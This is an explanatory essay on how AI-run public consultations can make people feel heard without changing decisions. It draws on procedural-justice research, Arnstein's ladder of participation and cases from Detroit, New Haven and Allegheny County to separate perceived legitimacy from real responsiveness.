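# How AI-run public consultations can raise felt legitimacy without changing decisions

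## Consultation, perceived legitimacy and responsiveness

In a public consultation, an authority asks for the views of the people a decision will affect before making it. Ministries consult on draft laws, regulators on new rules, and cities on housing, roads and bus timetables. The consulting body is the authority or company that asks for views and keeps the power to decide. A consultee is any person or organization that gives views. Public bodies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as interviewing consultees, sorting their submissions and drafting replies. These tools can leave people feeling better heard, but that does not necessarily mean their views have more influence on the decision.

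The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly wealthy democracies, places consultation midway between informing the public and working alongside it. *Citizen participation*, a chapter of the OECD's guidelines for officials, describes informing as a one-way flow of information from the government to the public. Consultation is two-way. The government defines the issue beforehand and supplies the relevant facts, consultees respond, and the government reports back on the outcome. Under what the guidelines call engagement, citizens also help set the agenda and propose the options, though the authority often still makes the final decision. So a consulting body frames the choice before anyone responds and makes the final decision afterwards. The OECD therefore advises authorities to organize participation only where it can make a difference.

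Unlike a vote, a consultation is not settled by a count, though people easily mistake one for the other. A single submission containing a fact the planners did not know can properly outweigh 500 that repeat one another. In everyday policymaking, the main function of participation is to build the evidence base for policy options, according to the OECD's *Taking action to achieve meaningful citizen participation*.

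A consultation also differs from a poll in that consultees select themselves, whereas pollsters try to question a sample that mirrors the population. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who speak in the public comment periods of US city councils tend to be older, whiter, more often male, better educated and more likely to own a home than other residents. A citizens' assembly addresses this by choosing its members, usually by lottery, and it gives them time to learn and argue together before they make recommendations. Assemblies are usually limited to 100 to 200 participants and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026). A consultation can accept responses from anyone who wants to write, and its consultees don't have to meet.

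### A bus route and two AI-run consultations

A city might propose closing a bus route to save money, open a consultation and receive 1,000 submissions. Suppmore than half, 600, oppose the closure, while 400 support it or take no clear side. This result would not show that 60% of residents want to keep the route, and the city would not be obliged to keep it. The city may have good grounds for closing the route anyway.

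Suppose the city runs the whole exercise with AI. One system interviews each consultee, a second groups the submissions by argument, and a third drafts the replies. Such tools exist. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* draws on 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts the applications into nine types, including chat assistants that answer citizens' questions, "sense-making" tools that cluster large volumes of text, and generators that draft material for the public.

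In one version of the story, the plan changes after the grouping turns up 40 submissions from hospital staff who finish work at midnight and have no other way home. The planners had looked only at daily passenger totals, in which those journeys barely show up. They check the claim, find it correct, close the daytime service and keep the late buses. In their published reply, they name the argument that persuaded them and explain why the other objections did not.

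In the other version, the only result is that people end up content. The interviewer is just as patient. Everyone consulted receives a warm, accurate summary of what they said, along with thanks and an assurance that the council values their contribution. The council then adopts a decision its staff had drafted before the consultation opened and closes the route, including the late buses. The summary report lists the 40 hospital workers under "accessibility concerns."

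### Two things to measure

The second city has gained perceived legitimacy, which is how far people say that a process was fair, gave them a hearing and deserves acceptance. *A Fair Process Matters* (Hirschl and Hudson, 2024), an article on how countries write constitutions, distinguishes legitimacy as legal validity or moral justification from the sociological sense, in which an institution is legitimate if the relevant public believes it deserves support for reasons beyond fear of punishment or hope of reward. Perceived legitimacy belongs to the sociological sense, so researchers measure it by asking people what they believe.

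Researchers measure perceived legitimacy and responsiveness with different questions. Fulay and colleagues, who built an AI interviewer and tested it in an experiment, divide process legitimacy into trust in the process, willingness to comply with its decisions, understanding of how the decisions were made, and the sense of being heard. They measured the last with statements such as "I felt heard during this process" and "I felt that my input was valuable in this process." Yan and colleagues asked residents whether their voice is heard in local government decisions and whether officials care what people like them think. *Towards a multifaceted measure of perceived legitimacy of participatory governance* (Haesevoets, Roets and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-item scale, tested on 4,583 respondents, with two items each for input (roughly, who gets to take part), throughput (how the procedure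 runs) and output (what comes of it).

Fulay and colleagues measured feeling heard with three items. The third was about whether the proposals had failed to reflect the respondent's own opinions and experiences. Answers to it correlated only weakly with answers to the other two, and the three-item scale had a reliability of 0.55, against 0.78 to 0.93 for the other parts of process legitimacy. The researchers suspect poor wording, and they may well be right, since the item is a clumsy negative. But it is also the only item about what the proposals contained, as the other two are about how the respondent felt.

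Responsiveness is the degree to which a decision, or the reasons a consulting body gives for it, depends on what consultees said. A process is wholly unresponsive if the body would have made the same decision and given the same reasons whatever consultees had said. The city that only left people content is in this position, because it would have made the same decision and sent much the same letter of thanks if it had received 600 submissions in favor of closure. The city that changed its plan was responsive, because it would have cut the late buses if the hospital staff had said nothing.

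Defined this way, responsiveness differs from agreement. If the city keeps the route because it receives a state grant, the 600 objectors get what they wanted without having influenced the decision. A city can also close the route entirely and still be responsive, if it engages with the argument about night shifts and its stated reasons would have been different without that argument.

### How they come apart

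The two quantities can vary independently, which gives four combinations. The bus route supplies an example of each.

| | Decision or reasons depend on submissions | Decision and reasons would have been the same anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Consultees feel heard | The city keeps the late buses because of the hospital workers' evidence, and tells consultees so. | The city sends 1,000 personal summaries and closes the route as already drafted. |
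| Consultees do not feel heard | The city keeps the late buses because of that evidence but publishes only a new timetable. Objectors see a cut and assume that nobody read their submissions. | The city collects submissions through a web form, sends an automatic receipt and closes the route as already drafted. |

The responsiveness gap is the difference between the influence people believe they had and the influence that can be measured. It is wide in the top right cell, where people overestimate their influence. In the bottom left cell, people underestimate their influence, and the remedy is mostly to report back to them.

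The making of South Africa's constitution in the 1990s is a likely real case for the top right. Hirschl and Hudson quote a member of the constitutional assembly who recalled that the public "felt like they'd been part of the process" and thought the result more legitimate for it. Yet Hudson's earlier research found that public input rarely changes a constitutional text much and matters mainly where political parties are weak or absent from the drafting, and South Africa's parties were neither. One drafter's recollection is weak evidence of what millions of people felt, and at least one keen participant felt otherwise. He wrote a series of letters of complaint in 1995 questioning whether his contributions had had any effect.

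Hirschl and Hudson have firmer evidence of their own, from two survey experiments across six countries in 2021. Taking part in drafting did little by itself to raise support for a constitution, but cues that the process had been fair raised it significantly. Support could therefore grow regardless of how much participation had shaped the text. If the same holds for consultations on bus routes, a consulting body could benefit from a process that looks fair even to residents who submitted nothing.

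A small study of an AI tool found that people can feel more heard without seeing the public as much more influential. Yan and colleagues had 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle use VoicesView, which retrieves and summarizes public comments from council meetings. The share who agreed that their own voice is heard in local government rose from 28% before using the tool to 46% afterwards, although no council had changed a decision in between. The share who thought that public commenters can influence the council barely changed, from 49% to 51%. The researchers had expected little change in this second measure because VoicesView contains nothing about how council members voted or why. They connect the rise in feeling heard to the voice effect, the finding that people judge a process as fairer when they have a chance to state their views, though participants here mostly read other people's views.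 Every participant used the tool, so there is no comparison group, and some of the rise may come from answering the same survey twice.

### How much influence people expect

Most people do not expect consultations to influence government much. The latest wave of the OECD's regular survey on trust in public institutions, from 2025, asked people in 33 member countries to imagine taking part in a consultation on reforming a policy area and to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the government would be to adopt the opinions expressed. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports that, on average, 32% gave a score of 6 or more. The OECD's *Governments must better engage all citizens to tackle growing gaps in trust* (2024) reports the same figure for the 2023 wave, which covered a slightly different set of countries.

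"Adopt" sets a high bar. No government could adopt the opinions of both the 600 and the 400, so a respondent who doubts that it would may be realistic. Respondents to the same survey also rated how much influence various actions have on what government does. The bar there was lower, because serious consideration by decision makers counted as significant influence. Even so, only 39% thought that taking part in a consultation has moderate or significant influence, compared with 68% for voting in elections. Only 31% were confident that their political system lets people like them have a say. Only 8% of respondents had taken part in a consultation in the previous year, so few of these answers rest on recent experience.

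The survey also included a question similar to the bus route case. When asked whether a national policy would change if more than half the people clearly opposed it, 39% thought this likely and 41% unlikely, according to the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026). The share who thought it likely rose by 3 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 across the 17 countries with data for every wave, and by more than 10 in Iceland, Korea and the United Kingdom.

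The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports a 47-point gap in trust in national government between people who feel that the political system gives them a say and people who do not. The gaps for specific barriers are much smaller. People who say that elected officials do not care what people like them want are 16 points less likely to trust the government than those who do not say so. For people who complain of too few opportunities to talk to officials, the difference is only 3 points. These are correlations, and distrust may just as easily cause the belief that officials do not care as result from it. But an official who reads them could reasonably conclude that seeming to care would raise trust more than opening another channel. An AI interviewer can seem to care at any hour and in any number of conversations.

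### Why a satisfaction survey misses the problem

AI lets a consulting body give each of 1,000 consultees a patient interview and a personal reply at little cost, then survey them all the next morning. The survey quickly measures how heard they feel, but establishing how far their words altered the decision is slow and awkward, and the answer may embarrass the people who would have to commission the work. A city that picks, adjusts or renews its system based on the survey can get better every year at leaving people content while its decisions stay what they would have been without the consultation. Some bodies will do this without meaning to, while others will engage in participation-washing, deliberately presenting a process as participatory when participants have no real power over the result. Better software does not solve this problem because, as the OECD concludes from the literature,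 AI tools cannot repair the disconnection between participation and decision-making.

A satisfaction survey cannot show whether submissions affected the decision, because consultees see only their own interview, the reply and the final decision. They do not see what the city would have decided had the submissions been different. If 80% of consultees in each of the two imagined cities agree that they felt heard, the survey results are the same, even though submissions can change the decision in only one of the cities.

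Hirschl and Hudson reasonably object that although participants may be unable to judge the effect of participation as a whole, they should be able to tell whether their own contribution made a difference. That is plausible for someone who proposed a particular clause and can look for it in the text. It is much less plausible for one of 600 people who made overlapping objections to a route closure. Once the route has closed, people outside the process can't tell whether staff weighed the objections honestly or drafted the decision in advance.

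Asking people directly about their influence also measures only what they believe. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues in which participants in AI-mediated deliberation felt, most of the time, that they had an impact on the final outcome. They may have been right, but their survey answers alone cannot show that.

The scores also depend on whether respondents got the outcome they wanted. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that whether people accept a decision depends chiefly on whether they like its outcome, and that democratic governments can achieve little through procedures. On that view, a low score after the closure may show only that respondents wanted to keep the bus, and a city that kept the route because of a state grant would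 score highly for listening. The OECD itself describes a perception survey as a record of how people receive and interpret government action, which complements indicators of how systems perform in practice. For the bus route, a performance indicator would have to start from the city's records of the draft decision, its date, and what changed in it after the submissions came in.

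## Why being heard raises felt fairness, and when it stops doing so

Research on the voice effect began with legal disputes. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and ways of settling them. The researchers left out words such as "judge" and "lawyer" so that students would not simply pick the system they knew. A strong majority thought it fairest for advocates of each side to present the evidence and for a neutral third party to decide. Later studies found the same preference in European countries where the judge leads the inquiry, according to MacCoun's review of the field, *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005).

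Thibaut and Walker analyzed procedures by who holds two kinds of control. Process control is the ability to influence which evidence and arguments the decision maker hears. Decision control is the ability to shape the result directly. Two neighbors who bargain over a fence have both. If they bring in a mediator, they hand over some process control but can still refuse any deal. In a trial argued by opposing lawyers, they keep process control but give up decision control. They have neither if an official both investigates and rules.

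People being consulted are in roughly the same position as the parties to a trial. The hospital workers can argue for the midnight buses, but the city decides. The workers have less process control than litigants do, though, because the city has already framed the question and supplied the facts.

People want process control more than officials tend to expect. In the 1980s New Jersey introduced compulsory but non-binding arbitration for car-accident claims worth up to $15,000, hoping to relieve its trial courts. Few of these cases had ever gone to trial, so the program could do little to reduce the courts' workload. The share of cases that the parties settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, and cases took longer to finish. MacCoun, who helped evaluate the program, reports that litigants' most common reason for wanting a hearing was to "tell my side of the story." Both plaintiffs and defendants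 rated this above winning or keeping costs down. These litigants had also passed up quick settlements, so the evidence doesn't rest only on what they said in a survey.

### Two explanations

Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation of the voice effect, in which people want to speak because speaking may get them a better result. Someone who must leave the decision to a judge can at least make sure the judge hears a good case. If this fully explains the effect, residents like being consulted about the bus route because their input might save it, and they should stop liking it once they learn that it can't.

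In the late 1980s Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation, the group-value model. People depend on groups, and on authorities who could neglect them or shut them out, so they watch for signs of where they stand. A council that asks residents for their views and listens politely shows them that they count as full members of the community. They can value that message even if they lose the bus service.

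Several findings that MacCoun reviews fit the group-value model. Among people involved in injury lawsuits in three US counties, feeling treated with dignity explained more of their satisfaction with the outcome than the length of the case or its cost to them did. Fair treatment also matters more to people who identify strongly with the group in question. In a survey of union members of various ethnicities, those who thought procedures were fair were generally more willing to accept a supervisor's decision, except for members who identified strongly with their minority group and weakly with American society. Presumably, a sign of good standing in a group matters little to people who don't much want to belong to it.

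Which explanation is right matters to anyone tempted to consult for show. If people value voice only as a way to influence the decision, an empty consultation will please them only as long as they think it might change something. It could please them even when they know it won't if the group-value model is right.

### Voice after the decision

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tried to separate the explanations by letting some people speak when it was too late to affect the decision. Their 179 participants were students who drew up schedules as a simulated job, and an experimenter set how many they had to complete.

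One group simply received its goal. In a second group, the experimenter announced the goal and said it was final but that he would still welcome comments. He heard the students out, then repeated the goal in what the researchers call "a calm and reassuring tone." In a third group, he described a tentative goal, invited the students' opinions, and then announced a lower final goal.

| | Mean rating of fairness | Mean rating of own control |
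|---|---|---|
| No voice | 2.43 | 1.68 |
| Voice after a final decision | 3.15 | 2.52 |
| Voice before the decision | 3.70 | 3.26 |

Speaking after a final decision raised the fairness rating by 0.72, more than half of the 1.27 gained by speaking beforehand. Perceived control followed the same pattern. The researchers found that perceived control explained some of the gain in fairness, but not all of it. Students therefore felt more fairly treated partly because they thought they had some influence and partly for reasons unrelated to influence.

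All three groups ended up with the same goal of 10 schedules, and none had any influence on it. The students who spoke before the decision first heard a figure of 12 and saw it drop to 10 after they commented. This was a staged concession, in which the experimenter proposed a harsher goal than he intended, then appeared to give way to the 10 he had planned all along. The students who felt most in control had the widest responsiveness gap because they credited themselves with the reduction.

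The staged concession also makes the experiment harder to interpret. Students in the third group spoke earlier than those in the second, and they also appeared to win a concession. The difference between 3.15 and 3.70 could come from the timing, from the apparent concession, or from the fact that 10 seems light to someone who was expecting 12. A group that spoke beforehand and got no concession would have helped separate these explanations.

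A city could easily copy the trick. If it wants to close one bus route, it can propose closing two, let people protest, and then keep one. Residents would believe they had saved a route. Even an outsider who compared the published proposal with the final plan would find that the plan had changed after the submissions came in. Only the city's internal papers from before the consultation would show that it had never planned to close the second route.

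The students who spoke after the decision may still have hoped to influence it. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, cite research suggesting that participants in such experiments often think their words may still have some effect. The control ratings support this, since students who had just heard that the goal was final still felt more in control than students nobody had asked. The experiment therefore can't show that people value speaking when they have no hope of influence. This is worrying for public consultation, because telling people plainly that nothing will change does not fully remove their feeling of influence. Lind and colleagues expected a larger effect when the decision maker hides that input is useless, and they suspected that this is the more common case outside the laboratory.

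### Everyone expects to win

Hildreth and colleagues took a more direct approach, asking people about their chances before they knew the result. In their first experiment, 129 students listed as many uses as they could for a cardboard box, and the half judged most creative would each win $5. Some then wrote a short case for why their ideas should win. The experimenters told the others that this step was usual but would be skipped, and had them write about their hometown instead.

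Students who had argued their case rated their chances of winning higher, as Thibaut and Walker had assumed people would, although half the group was going to lose whatever anyone wrote. They also rated the process somewhat fairer, at 6.88 on an eight-point scale against 6.48 for those who had not. But their greater optimism did not explain the higher fairness ratings.

A second experiment, with 355 participants, added questions about how respected and valued people felt. Feeling respected explained why participants who had a say found the process fairer than those who were openly refused one, but not why they found it fairer than a third group, who were never told they could make a case. Average fairness ratings were 6.58 for people who had a say, 6.28 for those never told of the option and 6.09 for those refused. Part of the voice effect may therefore be a reaction to being refused. Hildreth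 and colleagues suggest that where people expect a say, leaving it out would hurt about as much as refusing it. Cities that have consulted on every timetable for years have created that expectation.

The experimenters in both studies picked the winners and losers at random. In the first study they never graded the work, so the students' arguments had no effect on who won.

People may not need to speak to feel that a procedure is fair. The thesis *Action or opportunity* reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they found the procedure, while actually speaking did not. That would fit Hirschl and Hudson's findings on constitution-making. A city might likewise seem more legitimate to residents who saw the invitation but never answered it.

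### Judging the outcome by the process

Lind later worked with Kees van den Bos on fairness heuristic theory, which deals with when people rely on process. Living with others means letting them make decisions that affect us, often without knowing whether we can trust them. According to the theory, people look for clues in the fairness of the procedure and of the outcome. When they can't judge the outcome, they judge the authority by how it made the decision. They rely less on the procedure when they can judge the outcome or already know whether the authority is trustworthy.

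MacCoun describes several experiments that support this. Voice had a weaker effect on felt fairness when participants knew what others had received, when they learned the outcome before the procedure, and when they already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, but the effect rarely disappeared. MacCoun warns that almost all the direct tests took place in laboratories, and that nobody knows how often the conditions created there arise in ordinary life.

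People in public consultations may seldom have enough information to judge the decision itself. A resident who loses a bus route usually doesn't know whether the savings were necessary or whether other districts gave up as much, so she is likely to judge the closure partly by whether the city asked for her opinion and replied politely.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 independent samples drawn from laboratories, courts and workplaces. Fair procedures usually made the most difference to people who got an unfavorable outcome, and outcomes usually made the most difference to people who had faced unfair procedures. In one of the experiments, participants did a clerical task and could take more money than they were owed. They stole the most when the experimenter both underpaid them and treated them unfairly.

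Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not combine the results statistically, because the studies measured such different reactions, and their detailed list covers studies that found a significant interaction. The review is therefore better evidence that the pattern exists in many settings than of how large it is. But if the pattern holds for consultations, a city gains much more from seeming fair when it is about to do something unpopular than when it announces a new route that everybody wanted.

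### Fabricated justice

MacCoun describes a 1985 article in which the social psychologist Ron Cohen argued that, because employers and employees have conflicting interests, a firm may offer limited participation as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment." Cohen later used the term "fabrications of justice." According to the definition quoted in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice* (Fox, 1999), these are false beliefs that the people who benefit from an injustice have intentionally led the people it harms to hold. Because the definition requires intent, it covers a city that deliberately stages a concession over the bus routes, if the closure is unjust, but not one whose staff sincerely believe that their polite letters amount to listening, though its residents may be just as mistaken.

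MacCoun describes an example of the technique that a colleague saw at a settlement conference. The lawyers had agreed on a deal, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that she would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, called her into an empty courtroom and had her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. She could still have refused it, whereas a bus passenger can't refuse the closure. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a fellow researcher how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

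Both stories raise the issue of false consciousness, the Marxist idea that institutions keep people from seeing how a system works against them. Many scholars dislike the term because it implies that they understand ordinary people's interests better than those people do. MacCoun avoids this problem by treating false consciousness as an empirical question. Researchers can check whether people have an accurate picture of how an outcome came about without judging whether the outcome is just. They can compare the signs of fairness that people see with what people believe, those beliefs with the actual outcomes, and the signs of fairness with what determined the outcomes. In the bus case, a researcher could ask residents how much their submissions affected the plan and then compare their answers with the city's files.

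It is hard to find out what people want from a procedure, because their answers can change once they know the outcome. MacCoun cites work by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people who did not yet know the outcome preferred procedures that promised them the best result. Once they knew it, they judged procedures by how well they had been treated. Some of that change may come from people accepting the result they got. A city that surveys residents only after it has closed the route will learn mostly about how well it treated them, and less about the influence they had hoped for when they wrote in.

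MacCoun also wants researchers to study citizens less and authorities more, asking how authorities choose their procedures and why they sometimes choose empty ones. Fox criticizes the research more broadly, arguing that the finding that people care about procedure easily turns into advice that they should. Officials can then respond to an unfair result by drawing attention to the procedure.

### The value of respect

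The obvious reply is that respectful treatment is valuable in itself. New Jersey's litigants wanted to tell their side, and arbitration let them. MacCoun grants that the program failed to save time but notes that people chose the hearings for qualities they valued. It would be odd to say they were duped when they got what they had asked for. A patient hearing may also do a resident some good even when the bus service will be cut regardless.

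The reply is partly right, but according to the group-value model, people value being heard largely as a sign of how much the authority respects them. If the council does not intend to consider what residents say, it is politely misleading any resident who feels respected because she thinks it weighed her argument.

A consulting body can offer a respectful hearing without misleading anyone. The experimenter in Lind and colleagues' study told the second group that the goal was final, and those students still rated the process much higher than the students who weren't asked for their views did. A city with a settled plan to close a route could likewise say so, explain why, and invite people to describe how the closure will affect them. People would probably rate the process lower than if the city had staged a concession, but the city would keep much of the gain in felt fairness without leading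 anyone to believe they had changed the plan.

### When a say makes things worse

Having a say does not always help. The psychologist Robert Folger described a frustration effect, in which people who have a say and still get a bad outcome feel worse treated than people who had no say. Hildreth and colleagues' results suggest one way this could happen. If making a case leads everyone to expect to win, both the 600 objectors to the bus closure and the supporters among the other 400 may finish their submissions hopeful, and the city will have to disappoint one side.

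Folger's later theory of resentment fits this too. In MacCoun's summary, people are most discontented when they can easily imagine a better outcome and see little justification for the one they got. Asking residents for alternatives to a closure makes a better outcome easy to imagine. Folger and colleagues also found in 1979 that peers' opinions affect how people react to an unfair allocation. Objectors who read the same complaint from hundreds of neighbors are less likely to blame the result on their own bad luck.

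Fox, drawing on Cohen, notes that the frustration effect occurs in companies but is generally absent in courts. Employees can see that the managers asking for their views have a stake in the answer, so they dismiss the exercise as biased, whereas judges have a reputation for neutrality. A consulting body is more like an employer than a court, because it usually wrote the proposal, will carry it out, and decides which objections deserve an answer. People may still see it as neutral if its process looks enough like a court's, with a numbered docket, a hearing and a formal reply.

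Pseudo-voice is an invitation to speak from someone who does not intend to consider what is said. In a study of pseudo-voice at a Dutch healthcare organization, researchers surveyed 137 of the 325 employees they invited. The employees rated how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their manager took their input into account, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict there was in their team. Employees who saw an opportunity to speak but thought their manager ignored their input spoke up less. Those who spoke up less reported more conflict with colleagues.

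Employees who had an opportunity to speak tended to speak up more, and through that to have less conflict, but only if they rated their manager's disregard at 2.47 or lower on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 2.08, so the link was absent even at modest levels of suspicion. The cutoff depends on the sample size, and a one-time survey can't show whether suspicion made people quiet or quiet people were already more suspicious. Still, it is plausible that people stop making suggestions once they believe nobody reads them.

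Fourteen of the organization's managers also answered the researchers' questions. They rated managers' disregard of employee input at 2.50 on average, slightly higher than the employees' 2.08. The researchers took this to mean that employees were being deceived more often than they realized. Fourteen people and a difference of 0.42 are weak evidence for that, and the managers still described themselves as attentive on the whole. But the study is a rare attempt to compare people's beliefs about their influence with their managers' account, and it found the pattern Cohen would have feared, with employees thinking their input was disregarded less than managers said it was.

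### How far outcomes outweigh procedures

Esaiasson and colleagues based their doubts about procedures mainly on 27 experiments in Sweden, 18 with written scenarios and nine in school classes. In one scenario, experts, elected politicians or citizens in a referendum decided whether to ban religious symbols in schools. In the classroom experiments, the researchers gave each class money, worth $290 on average, to spend on a party or donate to Doctors Without Borders, and assigned procedures to classes at random.

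Getting the outcome they preferred raised participants' acceptance of a decision about twice as much as the better procedure did. This held even though many of the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or representatives, a much larger change than adding a consultation. The researchers then tested a real controversy, a local ban on begging, with 1,001 Swedish adults. Holding a referendum instead of a vote by local politicians had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on acceptance. A 2011 survey experiment in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate similarly found that how a decision was made did not generally affect whether people accepted it, though voters wanted more direct control when their core interests were at stake.

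This seems to conflict with some older research. In a study of US federal arbitration that MacCoun cites, litigants' decisions to accept an award were more closely associated with how fair they found the process than with the size of the award (standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). Esaiasson and colleagues convincingly explain much of the difference. In 25 of their 27 experiments, liking the outcome made people rate the procedure as fairer, so people who accept a decision and call the process fair may do both because they won. A strong link between felt fairness and acceptance is therefore weak evidence of what a city would gain by changing its procedure.

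The kind of decision probably also matters. An arbitrator decides one person's case after hearing that person, while a council that closes a route affects thousands of people. Esaiasson and colleagues note that most research on fair procedures concerns decisions about individuals. They also accept that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over the years even if they do little for any single policy, but their experiments did not test this.

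Felt fairness was easier to change than acceptance. The procedure made a significant difference to how fair people thought the decision was in 19 of the 27 experiments. A city that improves its consultation could therefore raise its fairness score while opponents of the closure remain nearly as unwilling to accept it as before. The gains in felt fairness also have limits, because Esaiasson found in separate work on responsiveness that people on the losing side have trouble believing that politicians listened.

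### Why the damage depends on detection

Pseudo-voice can raise a consulting body's standing as much as genuine voice does, as long as nobody notices. In Lind and colleagues' experiment, the students who gave the highest fairness ratings were those who believed the staged concession was real. The Dutch researchers likewise accept that managers can benefit from asking for input they ignore, provided that employees don't find out. People lose trust when they believe an authority has deceived them, but they can miss real deception or suspect it where there is none.

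Deception is easier to sustain when people are consulted only once. Employees deal with the same manager every week, and someone whose suggestions always come to nothing will eventually conclude that giving input is pointless and remember that the next time they are asked. A country drafting a constitution may consult its citizens on it only once in a generation. City councils fall somewhere in between because they consult often, but on different matters and with different residents, and few people follow a submission from one year to the next.

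Bodies that consult honestly can also lose trust. Employees may suspect pseudo-voice where there is none, particularly when managers don't explain how they used the input. A city that changes its plan without explaining why may lose more trust than one that ignores everyone's input but sends respondents 1,000 well-written letters.

A fall in trust is therefore an unreliable sign that a consultation has failed, and some harms occur even if nobody notices the failure. Hospital workers who finish at midnight lose their means of getting home whether or not they believe the council considered their evidence. If they do believe it, they may be less inclined to fight the decision. In six studies with 1,076 participants from minority groups in Belgium, South Africa and the United States, people who thought that institutions treated their group fairly were less supportive of social change. The last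 three studies were experiments, so the link probably doesn't arise only because contented people tend to see institutions as fair.

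## How institutions consult the public without changing their plans

People complained about consultation for show long before AI. In the 1960s the US government paid cities to rebuild poor neighborhoods and fight poverty, and it expected them to involve the residents. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorted what cities offered these residents into eight rungs, ranked by how much power each gave them over the result.

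The bottom two rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy, which she did not count as participation. She called the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may speak but nothing obliges officials to act on what they hear. Residents share or hold decision-making power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

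Manipulation turns participation into public relations. In one of Arnstein's examples, a local antipoverty agency asks a neighborhood council to sign a proposal for a center that will bring doctors, welfare staff and employment advisers under one roof. Nobody tells the signers that the $2 million-a-year center will only refer people to the same waiting lines across town. The signers proudly tell their neighbors that they took part in the planning.

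Therapy treats a complaint as a problem with the person who makes it. A father in Pennsylvania took his seriously ill baby to a hospital, where a doctor told him to go home and feed it sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the board of the local antipoverty agency, the board invited him to child-care sessions for parents and promised that someone would phone the hospital's director, but it did not investigate the hospital. An AI interviewer whose main purpose was to calm angry residents would belong on the same rung.

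Placation means giving a few people seats but keeping them in the minority. Cities put hand-picked members of the "worthy" poor on boards where established interests could outvote them. They also set up committees that could give advice indefinitely, but officials kept the right to judge whether the advice was feasible.

Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies. She wrote that real programs might need 150 rungs and that neither residents nor officials form a single bloc. The ladder also ranks programs by how much power residents have rather than by how responsive officials are, and officials can respond even when residents have no guarantee of influence. In her example from Denver, planners assumed that residents who overpaid at local stores needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the stores also gave them credit and cashed their welfare checks, so both sides agreed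 to set up new credit institutions instead. Arnstein classes this as consultation. Both cities in the bus example are on that rung too, although only one of them changed its plan.

### Five steps that protect a plan

Participation-washing usually combines some of five steps, none of which requires an outright lie: asking the public after the decision is made, narrowing the question, choosing who is heard, summarizing responses selectively, and reporting attendance as if it were influence.

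Detroit's police sought public input on facial recognition only after they had adopted it. In 2017 the department signed a contract for facial recognition software to use in its surveillance program, Project Green Light. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, a study of 22 documents about three US systems, report that it did so without public input or the city council's approval. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups had argued against the technology at several council hearings, and that September the council voted to extend the contract. The council could still have refused, so the hearings concerned a real decision. But opponents had to argue for taking away a tool that the police had used for three years, which is harder than arguing against buying one.

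Officials in New Haven, Connecticut, let residents vote on the parts of a program but not on who would control it. About 300 residents, most of them hostile, came to a meeting about a grant application under Model Cities, a federal program for poor districts. They wanted to know why they had had no part in writing it. The director of the local antipoverty agency replied that residents would be deeply involved once the money arrived, then called a vote on each component, asking, for example, who favored a health clinic and who opposed it. An observer whom Arnstein quotes found this "a little like asking who favors motherhood." The residents may well have wanted a clinic, but they had come to ask about control. The maneuver eventually failed. Residents demanded control, and their neighborhood corporation later received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant to write the plan itself.

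Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a screening tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county chose to consult its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge about the tool. Pandey and Saxena found no affected families among the participants in any of the county's documents. Presenters at community meetings explained that the tool used only data the county already owned, which addresses privacy. Other researchers heard affected families object that poverty should not count as a sign of danger to a child. The official documents contain no record of the county considering this objection, and it is unclear from them whether nobody raised it at the meetings or the county left it out.

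The 2020 Detroit hearing is an example of selective summary. Tawana Petty, an organizer, told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate justified his vote by saying that crime victims want "any and all tools that are possibly available." Pandey and Saxena argue that this reduced a charge of racial injustice to a preference, which the council could outweigh with other people's preferences. Their source is a local radio station's report, which is better evidence of how Tate explained his vote than of how the city recorded the testimony. A written summary can make the same reduction less visibly, as when the city in the bus example listed its hospital workers under "accessibility concerns."

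Allegheny County also reported attendance as if it were influence. In a 2019 Q&A, it called community engagement "a priority" and cited six meetings about the project, but the passage doesn't mention what anyone said at them. In 1969, Arnstein complained that officials measured participation by how many people came to meetings, took brochures home or answered a questionnaire. Van Geuns (2025) raises a similar objection about AI policy in *Beyond the Façade*, where he argues that organizations count the stakeholders they consult and the forums they hold but don't measure whether the input had any effect.

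### The critique of participatory AI

Researchers who study AI have mostly applied this criticism to projects that invite the public to help build or oversee AI systems. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) calls this "participation for AI" and distinguishes it from "AI for participation," where consultations use AI as a tool. But an organization can keep control of the outcome in the same ways in both.

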